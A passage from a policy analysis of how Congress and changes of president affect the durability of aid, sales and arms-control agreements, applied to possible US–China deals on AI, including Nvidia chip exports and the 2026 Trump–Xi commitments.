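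Opponents argued that if Americans paid to scrap old Russian missiles, Russia could spend what it saved on new ones. Congress never ended the programme on these grounds, but it required the president to certify each year that recipients were meeting conditions such as complying with arms-control agreements. In 1996 it also barred spending on housing for retired officers and on job retraining. Both kinds of spending had a security purpose, since unemployed officers might sell what they knew, but they looked like ordinary aid. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush declined to certify Russia's compliance, and new projects stopped until Congress allowed the president to waive the conditions.

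The programme survived American anger over Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but Russia later ended it. In 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the agreement on its existing terms, and most of the remaining work in Russia stopped at the end of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 fared much worse. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States promised to arrange two nuclear power reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' cost of about $4.6 billion, while the United States would pay mainly for the oil.

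President Clinton did not ask Congress to approve the deal with North Korea. Less than three weeks after American officials signed it, Republicans won both chambers, and he then needed their votes to buy the oil it promised. Senator John McCain called the policy appeasement. Others said that it rewarded North Korea for breaking its earlier promises, and that a government that had hidden one nuclear programme would hide another.

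Congress nevertheless kept paying. The American contribution to the international body that ran the project rose from $22 million in 1996 to about $90 million in 2002 and totaled roughly $400 million, a tiny sum by Pentagon standards. But oil prices varied and the appropriations often fell short, so the body went into debt and delivered oil late. North Korea cited the delays in 1998 when it threatened to resume work at its reactor site.

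Later that year North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and American intelligence agencies suspected that it was building a secret nuclear plant underground. The House responded by passing a foreign aid bill with no money for the oil. Congress restored the money, with conditions. American inspectors visited the site in 1999 and found empty tunnels, but opposition continued. In May 2000 the House voted 374 to 6 for a bill that would have required Congress to approve the transfer of key reactor parts.

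The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped shipping oil and never finished the power reactors they had promised. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its own reactor and left the treaty that bars most countries from having nuclear weapons.

Funding for the oil survived about eight annual budgets, longer than one might expect given how unpopular the recipient government was. But opponents could do damage without winning a vote, because small appropriations and extra conditions made the United States look unreliable. A programme of payments to China could fail in the same way. Congress might fund 80% of what a president had promised, six months late, and Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the deal still held.

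### Iran's money

The Iranian case involved much larger sums, and most of the money already belonged to Iran. Sanctions had frozen roughly $100 billion of its reserves in foreign banks. The 2015 nuclear deal released them, though the US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use only about half, because debts and other commitments tied up the rest. Opponents of the deal usually said that President Obama had given Iran $150 billion.

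A far smaller payment to Iran did more political damage. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran's government paid $400 million into an American account for weapons it never received. In January 2016 the two governments settled the dispute for $1.7 billion, including interest. Obama announced the settlement, but his administration did not say it was flying the first $400 million to Tehran in foreign banknotes. The aircraft arrived on the day Iran released several American prisoners.

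Congress had no vote on the payment to Iran. The $400 million came from the old account, and the interest came from a permanent fund that the government uses for court judgments and settlements. When reporters revealed the cash payment in August 2016, Republicans called it a ransom. The administration replied that Iran might have won more in court and that sanctions had made an ordinary bank transfer impractical. It also admitted that it had held the money back until the prisoners were leaving. In September the House voted 254 to 163 to ban such payments.

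The first planeload was less than 1% of the money Iran could use after the deal, but it was much easier to picture than a change in the status of bank reserves. Trump described the cash at rallies while running for president and was still doing so years after he withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal. When Iran fired missiles at American bases in January 2020, he said money released by Obama had paid for the missiles.

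In September 2023 President Biden let about $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, on the condition that Iran spend it only on food, medicine and similar goods. Hamas attacked Israel three weeks later. Officials stressed that Iran had not spent any of the money, but within days the United States and Qatar quietly agreed to keep Iran from using it. The House then voted 307 to 119 to make the block permanent, with about ninety Democrats in favour.

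The $6 billion had several of the protections that supporters of benefit-sharing recommend, including limits on its use, third-party monitoring and a way to stop it. These protections let the administration retreat quickly, but they did not make the policy easier to defend after an attack in which Iran's direct role was unclear.

### Selling AI chips to China

Gifts and released funds are politically vulnerable because the rival gets money and Americans get none. Chip sales send money the other way. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, sells them to Chinese firms at a profit.

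American rules had barred Nvidia's best chips from China since 2022, so the company designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. The table shows what happened to the H20 and its successors.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks H20 sales |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses the decision |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips. Chinese officials discourage companies from buying them |
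| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Congress leaves limits on chip exports out of its defence bill |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets licensing rules for the H200 |
| July 2026 | Three bills to restrict sales are set to join the Senate's next defence bill |
| December 2026 | The last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed gives it |

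Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly defended the administration's decision to sell by saying that China would get only older chips and that its developers would come to depend on American technology. He also linked the July reversal to a trade agreement in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need. That made the sale part of an exchange, like the benefit-sharing deals discussed earlier, except that China did not limit its AI research in return.

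Trump's third argument was that taxpayers were making money from the government's share of the revenue. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American. Critics asked why a chip that was too dangerous to sell became safe once the government took a cut. They also pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that Congress had banned fees for export licences. In January 2026 the administration dealt with part of the legal problem by having the chips pass through the United States and charging a 25% import tariff on them.

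China then largely declined the offer. Its internet regulator had questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about whether the H20 had hidden controls that would let Americans track it or shut it down, and officials later pressed Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers. China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow who told senators that controls should be much stricter, thinks this may reflect Chinese resistance as much as American licensing. Some officials in Beijing may want Chinese laboratories to depend on Huawei. Others may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or already getting better chips than the H200 through smuggling and rented data centres abroad.

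The mere possibility of hidden controls gave Chinese officials a reason to tell companies not to buy. Any offer of technology that Washington can switch off could raise the same objection, even though the switch is meant to reassure Congress.

### The three bills

Nvidia's sales to China survived a first challenge in Congress in 2025. The Senate had added to its version of the annual defence bill the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and that it did not reach the final bill. Large companies were divided, since Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of the same chips, supported the measure.

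By the summer of 2026, Nvidia's opponents had a larger legislative package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) describes three bills that members of both parties had introduced while the administration was loosening its own rules. The table gives the bills' main terms as Faisal reported them on 4 December.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
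| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, after giving those countries 150 days to tighten their own rules |

A spying scandal could then help opponents of any deal with China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and a Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

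House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress had not yet passed anything, but Chinese AI companies were already looking for Nvidia computing power to rent outside China because they feared that Washington would restrict their remote access.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that senators of both parties were "of one mind" about national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting the country at risk for profit. Scott backed the bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*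 (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

As of 5 December the bills were not law. Congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence bill within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Trump could veto it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending, including money for the war with Iran. In the same report, the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) puts support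 for the bills at between 60% and 66% of likely voters.

The scandal probably sped the bills up, but the opposition predates it, since the bills were on course to join the Senate's bill four months earlier. The bills are also weaker than the speeches suggest. Scott said the door to China "must be slammed shut", yet the OVERWATCH Act would still let the administration license the H200 unless Congress objected. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check and, in the version that a House committee passed in March, would give it up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026), a blogger, complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version does not require surprise inspections, so anyone facing an inspection could move the evidence before the auditors arrived.

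### Whether a sale is easier to defend than a gift

A sale has a large advantage over a gift because it can go ahead unless Congress stops it. Clinton needed Congress to approve new money for North Korea's oil every year. Trump needed no money for H200 sales, so opponents had to find a bill he would be unwilling to veto. They failed in 2025 and tried again a year later.

The OVERWATCH Act would remove some of this advantage, though perhaps not much, by letting Congress review individual licences. Congress has had a similar right to object to foreign arms sales since the 1970s but has never blocked one that way, because a president can veto the objection. Still, each review would give opponents a date, a named Chinese customer and a reason to hold a hearing.

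Sales also create defenders, but those with a lot of money at stake can become targets. At the hearing, Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the OVERWATCH Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. Warren's charge that Huang had sold out the country for profit would make no sense if the technology were a gift.

The objection about relative gains applies equally to aid and sales. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad if the government allowed it, and that Katie Britt, a Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". They disagreed about what China could do with the chips, and China's willingness to pay for them did not settle the disagreement.

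Calling a product old may also reassure people less than expected. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggested limiting benefits to technology a few generations behind the best, but Feith says Huawei's latest chip is still worse than one Nvidia released in 2022. A chip that American companies are replacing can therefore be better than anything China makes in quantity. An old product helps a rival more when the rival is further behind, which also makes it easier for a senator to point this out.

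The seller also cannot easily show where a chip ends up. Huang admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said Nvidia could not always identify the final users because they were not its own customers. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. He also describes a gap in American rules that apparently let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips for months, until the Commerce Department closed it on 31 May 2026. On these figures, China got far more from smuggling and loopholes than from licensed H200s.

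Selling monitored access to AI models would avoid smuggling, because the chips would stay in American hands, but it would leave the models open to what Feith calls a distillation attack. A Chinese laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to an American model and use the answers to train an imitation. It could use a hospital's account as cover. American companies could look for suspicious patterns of use, but one proven case would give opponents in Congress the same argument that smuggled chips gave them in 2026.

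### Why some programmes lasted

The programme may have survived because Americans no longer saw the recipient as an enemy, because the money went to American firms, or because voters could easily see how it made them safer. Two commercial cases help to test these explanations.

The United States sold grain to the Soviet Union for most of the 1970s and 1980s. President Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Farmers were furious. Ronald Reagan was far more hostile to Moscow than Carter, but he promised during his campaign to end the embargo, and he did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

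After the 2015 nuclear deal, Boeing agreed to sell Iran's national airline 80 passenger jets with a list price of $16.6 billion, and said the order would support tens of thousands of American jobs. In November 2016 the House voted 243 to 174 to stop the Treasury from authorising such sales. Opponents of the sale said the airline had carried weapons and fighters to Syria. The Trump administration cancelled the licences in 2018, before Boeing had delivered any aircraft.

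| Case | Still seen as an enemy? | Money to American firms? | Security benefit easy to see? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | No | Yes | Yes | Ran for nearly all of its planned term |
| Nunn-Lugar | Much less than before | Yes | Yes | Lasted over 20 years, until Russia ended most of it |
| Grain for the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | No | Continued, apart from a 16-month embargo |
| Oil for North Korea | Yes | Very little | No | Lasted eight years, with late deliveries |
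| Iran's released funds | Yes | No | Disputed | Became a campaign issue for years |
| Boeing jets for Iran | Yes | Yes | No | Cancelled before delivery |
| AI chips for China | Yes | Yes | No | Reversed twice in 2025, with new limits close to passing in 2026 |

The first explanation fits the two most successful programmes, but the recipient did not have to be friendly. Grain sales recovered at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, and Congress kept funding oil for North Korea for eight years. Hostility does seem to make a programme fragile, and a rocket test or an attack by the recipient's ally can nearly end it.

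Money for domestic firms helped in several cases but did not save Boeing's sale or protect Nvidia from new limits. The difference may be partly that farmers lived in many states and voted in large numbers, whereas Boeing and Nvidia were single companies that a senator could criticise without offending most constituents. The product also matters. Few Americans thought of wheat as military equipment, even though it feeds soldiers, while aircraft can carry weapons and Nvidia's chips can train military AI.

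The strongest evidence for the third explanation comes from November 1991, when senators who would not vote for aid to Moscow voted overwhelmingly to destroy its missiles. The North Korean freeze, by contrast, probably prevented the production of enough plutonium for dozens of bombs, but voters could not see that benefit as they could see the rocket North Korea fired over Japan. Lugar could publish a count of destroyed warheads, while defenders of the chip sales could only predict that Chinese developers would grow dependent on American products.

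Seven cases are too few to separate the three explanations properly, especially since the two most successful programmes fit all three. Presidents also choose which offers to make, and may never propose those that Congress would reject. Still, no programme in the table combined a hostile recipient with a security benefit that Americans could easily see, which a deal on AI would need to do.

A version of Nunn-Lugar for AI might come closest to a form of sharing that Congress would accept. The United States could pay American companies to install monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres, or to buy and remove chips from a project that China had agreed to stop. A president could then report how many chips inspectors were watching, and the money would go to firms in several states. But Russia accepted American contractors at its weapons sites when it was poor and badly needed the help, which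 is not true of China. China's leaders also refused chips that they had to pay for, partly because they feared Americans might have tampered with them.

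## Ratifying an agreement and keeping it through changes of government

A programme that paid American firms to monitor Chinese data centres would need an agreement with Beijing. The president could make that agreement in several ways, and the choice would affect who could block the agreement, whether it could fund anything and how easily the next president could end it.

### Three ways to make an agreement

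A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. Even a ratified treaty cannot authorize spending, because under the Constitution money can leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it. A treaty that promised yearly payments to China would need two-thirds of the Senate once, and the payments would then need a majority of both houses every year.

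A president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary law, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. This takes a majority in each house, although Senate rules usually let 41 senators prevent a vote. The law can also fund the agreement.

The president can also make a commitment alone, but it can cover only what existing law allows, such as granting export licences, waiving some sanctions or holding back from an attack.

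| Route | Who has to approve | Can it provide money? | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | No, Congress has to pass a separate law | By giving notice, usually without a vote |
| Law | Both houses (in practice 60 senators) and the president | Yes | By getting Congress to repeal it, or by using any waiver it contains |
| Executive commitment | The president | Only money that Congress has already approved for the purpose | By announcement |

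Treaties are less secure than the two-thirds rule for Senate approval suggests. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting missile defences, but in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or a new law, but no court has ruled on whether Congress has the power to do this.

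Letting Chinese hospitals buy monitored access to American models might need only an executive commitment, since it would use no public money. A firm limit on American AI research would probably need a law, because a president has little power to order a private company to stop training a model. A 1961 law also bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or by law, and nobody has settled whether an AI model counts as an armament. The part of MAIM that restrains American projects would face the same obstacles.

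### Five arms-control agreements

| Agreement | President | What happened in Congress | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Carter | The Senate never voted | Both sides kept to most of its limits until 1986 |
| INF Treaty | Reagan | Senate approved, 93–5 (1988) | Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton | Senate rejected, 48–51 (1999) | It never took effect |
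| New START | Obama | Senate approved, 71–26 (2010) | It expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama | Opponents failed to block it (2015) | Trump withdrew in 2018 |

In June 1979, President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers. To win over hawkish senators, Carter approved a large new missile and promised bigger defence budgets. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by 9 votes to 6, less than the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote.

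An unratified agreement can last for years if keeping it requires little sacrifice. Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II, which the Senate never approved, yet as president he kept to most of its limits until 1986. This mainly meant retiring old submarines as new ones entered service. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, a book of case studies, is therefore only partly right to give SALT II as an example of a treaty whose benefits were lost because the Senate did not consent.

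Reagan's INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some conservatives took out newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, but the Senate, which Democrats controlled, approved the treaty easily. The terms helped because they gave senators worried about relative gains little to complain about. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side could watch the other do it.

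Bower (2008) records that the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 counted as the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. Republican leaders had kept the treaty in committee for two years, then gave its supporters less than two weeks to prepare for a vote. Sixty-two senators asked for a delay, but the vote went ahead and the treaty fell 19 votes short.

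Opponents of the test ban argued that other countries could hide small underground explosions, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly argue that China might hide a training run, and that the United States might come to need the research it had given up. The Senate rejected a permanent test ban, but the American government, which had stopped its own nuclear tests in 1992, still did not resume them.

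### What New START cost

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Barack Obama needed Republican votes to ratify it. Many Republican senators followed Jon Kyl on the subject, and he wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years, along with new submarines, bombers and missiles. Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit his plans for missile defence.

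Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, but 13 Republicans voted for it. It needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and got 71.

The United States went on building the new weapons, the side payment for the treaty, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired three years later. Supporters of arms control might still think the bargain worthwhile because it brought twelve years of limits and inspections, though the pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020.

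An AI agreement might need a similar bargain, and the obvious concession would be more money for military AI. That could defeat the agreement's purpose, because the United States would be assuring Chinese leaders that it did not seek dominance while starting a large new programme that looked like preparation for it.

### How Obama avoided a vote of approval on Iran

Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an executive commitment because he had no hope of finding 67 senators to support it. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel such a deal at once.

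Congress then passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House, which gave it time to study the deal before Obama could lift the sanctions it had imposed. But Congress could block the deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. He needed just 34 senators to uphold a veto, whereas a treaty would have needed the support of 67. Forty-two senators supported the deal, enough to prevent a final vote on the resolution.

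The same law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. For Obama this was routine, but it forced Donald Trump to repeatedly endorse a deal he had promised to end. He certified compliance twice in 2017, refused in October and withdrew in May 2018, about 28 months after the main terms took effect. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and Trump did not need it to.

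Regular checks that reassure legislators can also give a hostile president repeated chances to leave the agreement. A deal on AI could instead stay in force unless the president reported a violation. Congress might like that less, but a reluctant president would not have to endorse a predecessor's agreement four times a year.

### Why doves pay more than hawks

Carter and Obama both had to offer military spending to get votes for arms control. Reagan had already overseen a large military build-up, so he had less need to show he was strong on defense. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) explains the difference with a formal model of ratification and compares the model with the history of American arms control.

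Most voters and many legislators cannot judge a complicated treaty for themselves, so they judge it by who signed it. They assume that a treaty signed by a hawk is probably safe, but that a dove might have signed a bad one. In the model, a dovish president can overcome this suspicion by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, usually by spending more on defence in areas the treaty does not cover. Doves therefore do not necessarily fail more often than hawks, but they have to concede more at home to get a treaty ratified.

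To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the AI deals that China might accept are good, meaning they would make Americans safer, and the other half are bad. A hawkish president would sign 80% of the good deals and 10% of the bad ones. A dovish president would sign 95% of the good deals and 60% of the bad ones. A hawkish senator who has studied the details would endorse 70% of the good deals and 10% of the bad ones.

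| What voters know about a deal | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| A hawkish president signed it | 89% |
| A dovish president signed it | 61% |
| A dovish president signed it and the hawkish senator endorsed it | 92% |

The dove values the senator's support highly, so the senator can ask for large concessions in return. But large concessions could make the endorsement less informative. If they led the senator to endorse 90% of good deals and half of the bad ones, the last figure would fall to 74%.

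Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the hawk's advantage in survey experiments on ordinary Americans. They varied whether a fictional president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he tried to improve relations with a rival. Respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see that hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the policy succeeded or failed. This suggests that a hawk could take more political risk on an AI deal, because failure would hurt a hawk less than a dove.

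Kreps and colleagues point out that the labels "hawk" and "dove" would lose their meaning if leaders regularly acted against type. A president who kept making concessions to China, for example, would eventually lose the credibility as a hawk that could help justify the next one.

### The chance of lasting ten years

Even a ratified agreement has to survive renewals. The yearly payment in the earlier example had a 90% chance of passing each vote, so it had about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If each vote had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of lasting ten years would be about 60%.

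| Chance of renewal each year | Chance of lasting four years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |

Supporters could improve the programme's odds by asking Congress to vote on its funding less often. If Congress provided money for five years at a time, two votes with an 80% chance each would give the programme a 64% chance of lasting ten years, slightly better than the 60% chance from ten annual votes at 95% each. Congress could still take the money back, as it did in July 2025 with about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved.

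Elections add another risk. Suppose the winner of each presidential election has a 70% chance of keeping the agreement. An executive commitment that needed no funding would then have a 49% chance of surviving two elections. If it also needed funding every year, with a 95% chance of getting it each time, its chance of lasting ten years, through both elections, would be about 29%.

A treaty or law might raise the 70%, since breaking it would be more conspicuous and might require help from Congress. The INF Treaty survived seven presidential elections before a president ended it, though by then Washington had been accusing Russia of violations for several years. The Iran deal did not survive the first presidential election after it was made.

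A threat, by contrast, can survive a change of government. In January 1980 Carter warned that the United States would use force, if necessary, to stop any outside power from taking control of the Persian Gulf. Reagan disagreed with Carter about most things but kept this threat, as did later presidents. None of them needed Congress to renew it, although Congress paid for the ships, bases and military command that made it believable.

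A new president could drop a sabotage threat without a vote, just as he or she could drop an executive promise. If the chance of keeping the threat were again 70% at each election, it would also have a 49% chance of surviving two elections. The threat would still be more durable in practice, because it would need no yearly vote on funding and Chinese leaders might not know that a president had dropped it. A president who had privately ruled out an attack could say nothing and still benefit from China's caution.

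A threat is also easier to revive than a payment. A president could renew a threat in a speech, but restarting a cancelled payment would require going back to Congress and persuading China to trust a country that had backed out once.

A new president could probably abandon a predecessor's threat without losing much support, because voters would not see it as breaking the president's own promise. Chinese leaders might therefore see the first months of a presidency as a good time to test the threat. It could remain official policy through several elections and still fail in the first crisis after one of them.

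### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Everything they agreed about AI was an executive commitment.

The two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at their May meeting and put both to work at the September meeting. In September they also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that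 the meeting left the hardest questions unresolved, including competition over technology.

Trump showed little interest in going further. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But before the Shenzhen meeting, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Of the official plans, this exchange came closest to sharing something useful about AI.

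After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi's view that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and an intention to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, but no specific promise about military decisions. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

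Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The administration was offering China an assurance while giving it less technology. Bessent argues in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that competition has nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans in charge, and that American companies need to stay ahead.

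Promises like these have a mixed record. President Biden's government held only one official round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump, who had reversed many of Biden's policies, claimed a broader version of that promise as an achievement. The promise probably survived because it required no sacrifice and gave opponents little to attack.

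Trade relations looked less stable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. A fourth meeting, in Miami in mid-December, was due to take up the truce again. A deal that both governments had to renew every two months, with a 95% chance of renewal each time, would have less than a 5% chance of lasting ten years.

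### What members of Congress asked for

Some Democrats wanted Trump to go further on safety. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) quotes their argument that talks should "address the dangers that neither country can manage alone".

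Five days later 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, asked Trump for a formal agreement with technical means of checking compliance, and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) notes that they cited nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a model. Seventeen is about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty would need if all 100 senators voted, although others might support an agreement once they saw its terms.

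Neither letter proposed giving China money or technology. One of the 17 signatories, Elizabeth Warren, appeared the same day at a news conference where the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Schumer and Warren were pressing for votes on the chip bills, one of which had passed a House committee 42 to 0. These Democrats supported both a safety agreement and tighter export controls. A think tank report, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came a little closer to sharing by suggesting that the two countries find a way to exchange AI research.

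Republicans also had reasons to support a cautious agreement. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious dangers without giving up the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026), but neither he nor Thune was endorsing a treaty with China.

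Republicans also protected Trump from the charge of appeasement. Before the September summit, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, rejected suggestions that Trump might concede too much and said the United States was negotiating from strength (IANS's *Republican senator rejects China ‘sellout’ charge* (2026)). A Democratic president on equally warm terms with Xi could hardly have expected the same help. But the protection had limits. Hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, two Republican committee chairmen warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on China (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). They urged support for American competitors but did not attack the agreement on military AI.

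### What could pass after January 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Trump will remain president until January 2029. Reagan also faced a Democratic Congress when he sought approval of the INF Treaty. His support reassured Republicans, and many Democrats already wanted arms control. The Senate approved the treaty in an election year, less than six months after he signed it, so an AI agreement would not have to be ready at the start of the new Congress.

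A narrow agreement on testing AI models and keeping humans in control of weapons might therefore have a better chance in 2027 or 2028 than under a Democratic president. If Democrats held 55 Senate seats, they would still need at least 12 Republicans to ratify a treaty or five to force a vote on a law. Trump would also have to want the agreement, and his remarks in September and November suggest that he would prefer informal promises that don't restrict American companies.

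Adding payments or advanced chips to an agreement could lose the votes of members of Congress who would have accepted its safety rules alone. The Democrats who wanted talks had just accused Trump of giving China too much technology, and many Republicans supported the same chip bills. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw new chip curbs and changing politics in Washington as tests of how long good relations with China would last.

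Trump could keep the incident channel and the promise on military AI without asking the new Congress for anything, but his successor could let both lapse just as easily. If that successor were a Democrat who wanted to turn them into a treaty, Republican senators would probably ask for something in return, as Kyl did. Funding protection for American data centres, which Mazarr favours, would be a safer concession than funding new AI weapons, because it would give China less reason to fear an attack.

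## Whether China's leaders face comparable pressures

A new American president could drop the promises that Trump made to Xi Jinping in 2026, and Congress could refuse to fund anything larger. Xi faces no competitive election, China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and its legislature does not vote down treaties that the leadership wants. He should therefore find it easier than an American president to share AI gains, accept a share or threaten sabotage. But Chinese leaders still have to consider rivals inside the Communist Party and public anger.

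### Who could punish a Chinese leader

Fearon expected audience costs to be higher in democracies. The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this in 2008, arguing that many dictators face them too. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) lists her three conditions: people at home must be able to punish the leader, they must dislike the leader backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader could be punished for it.

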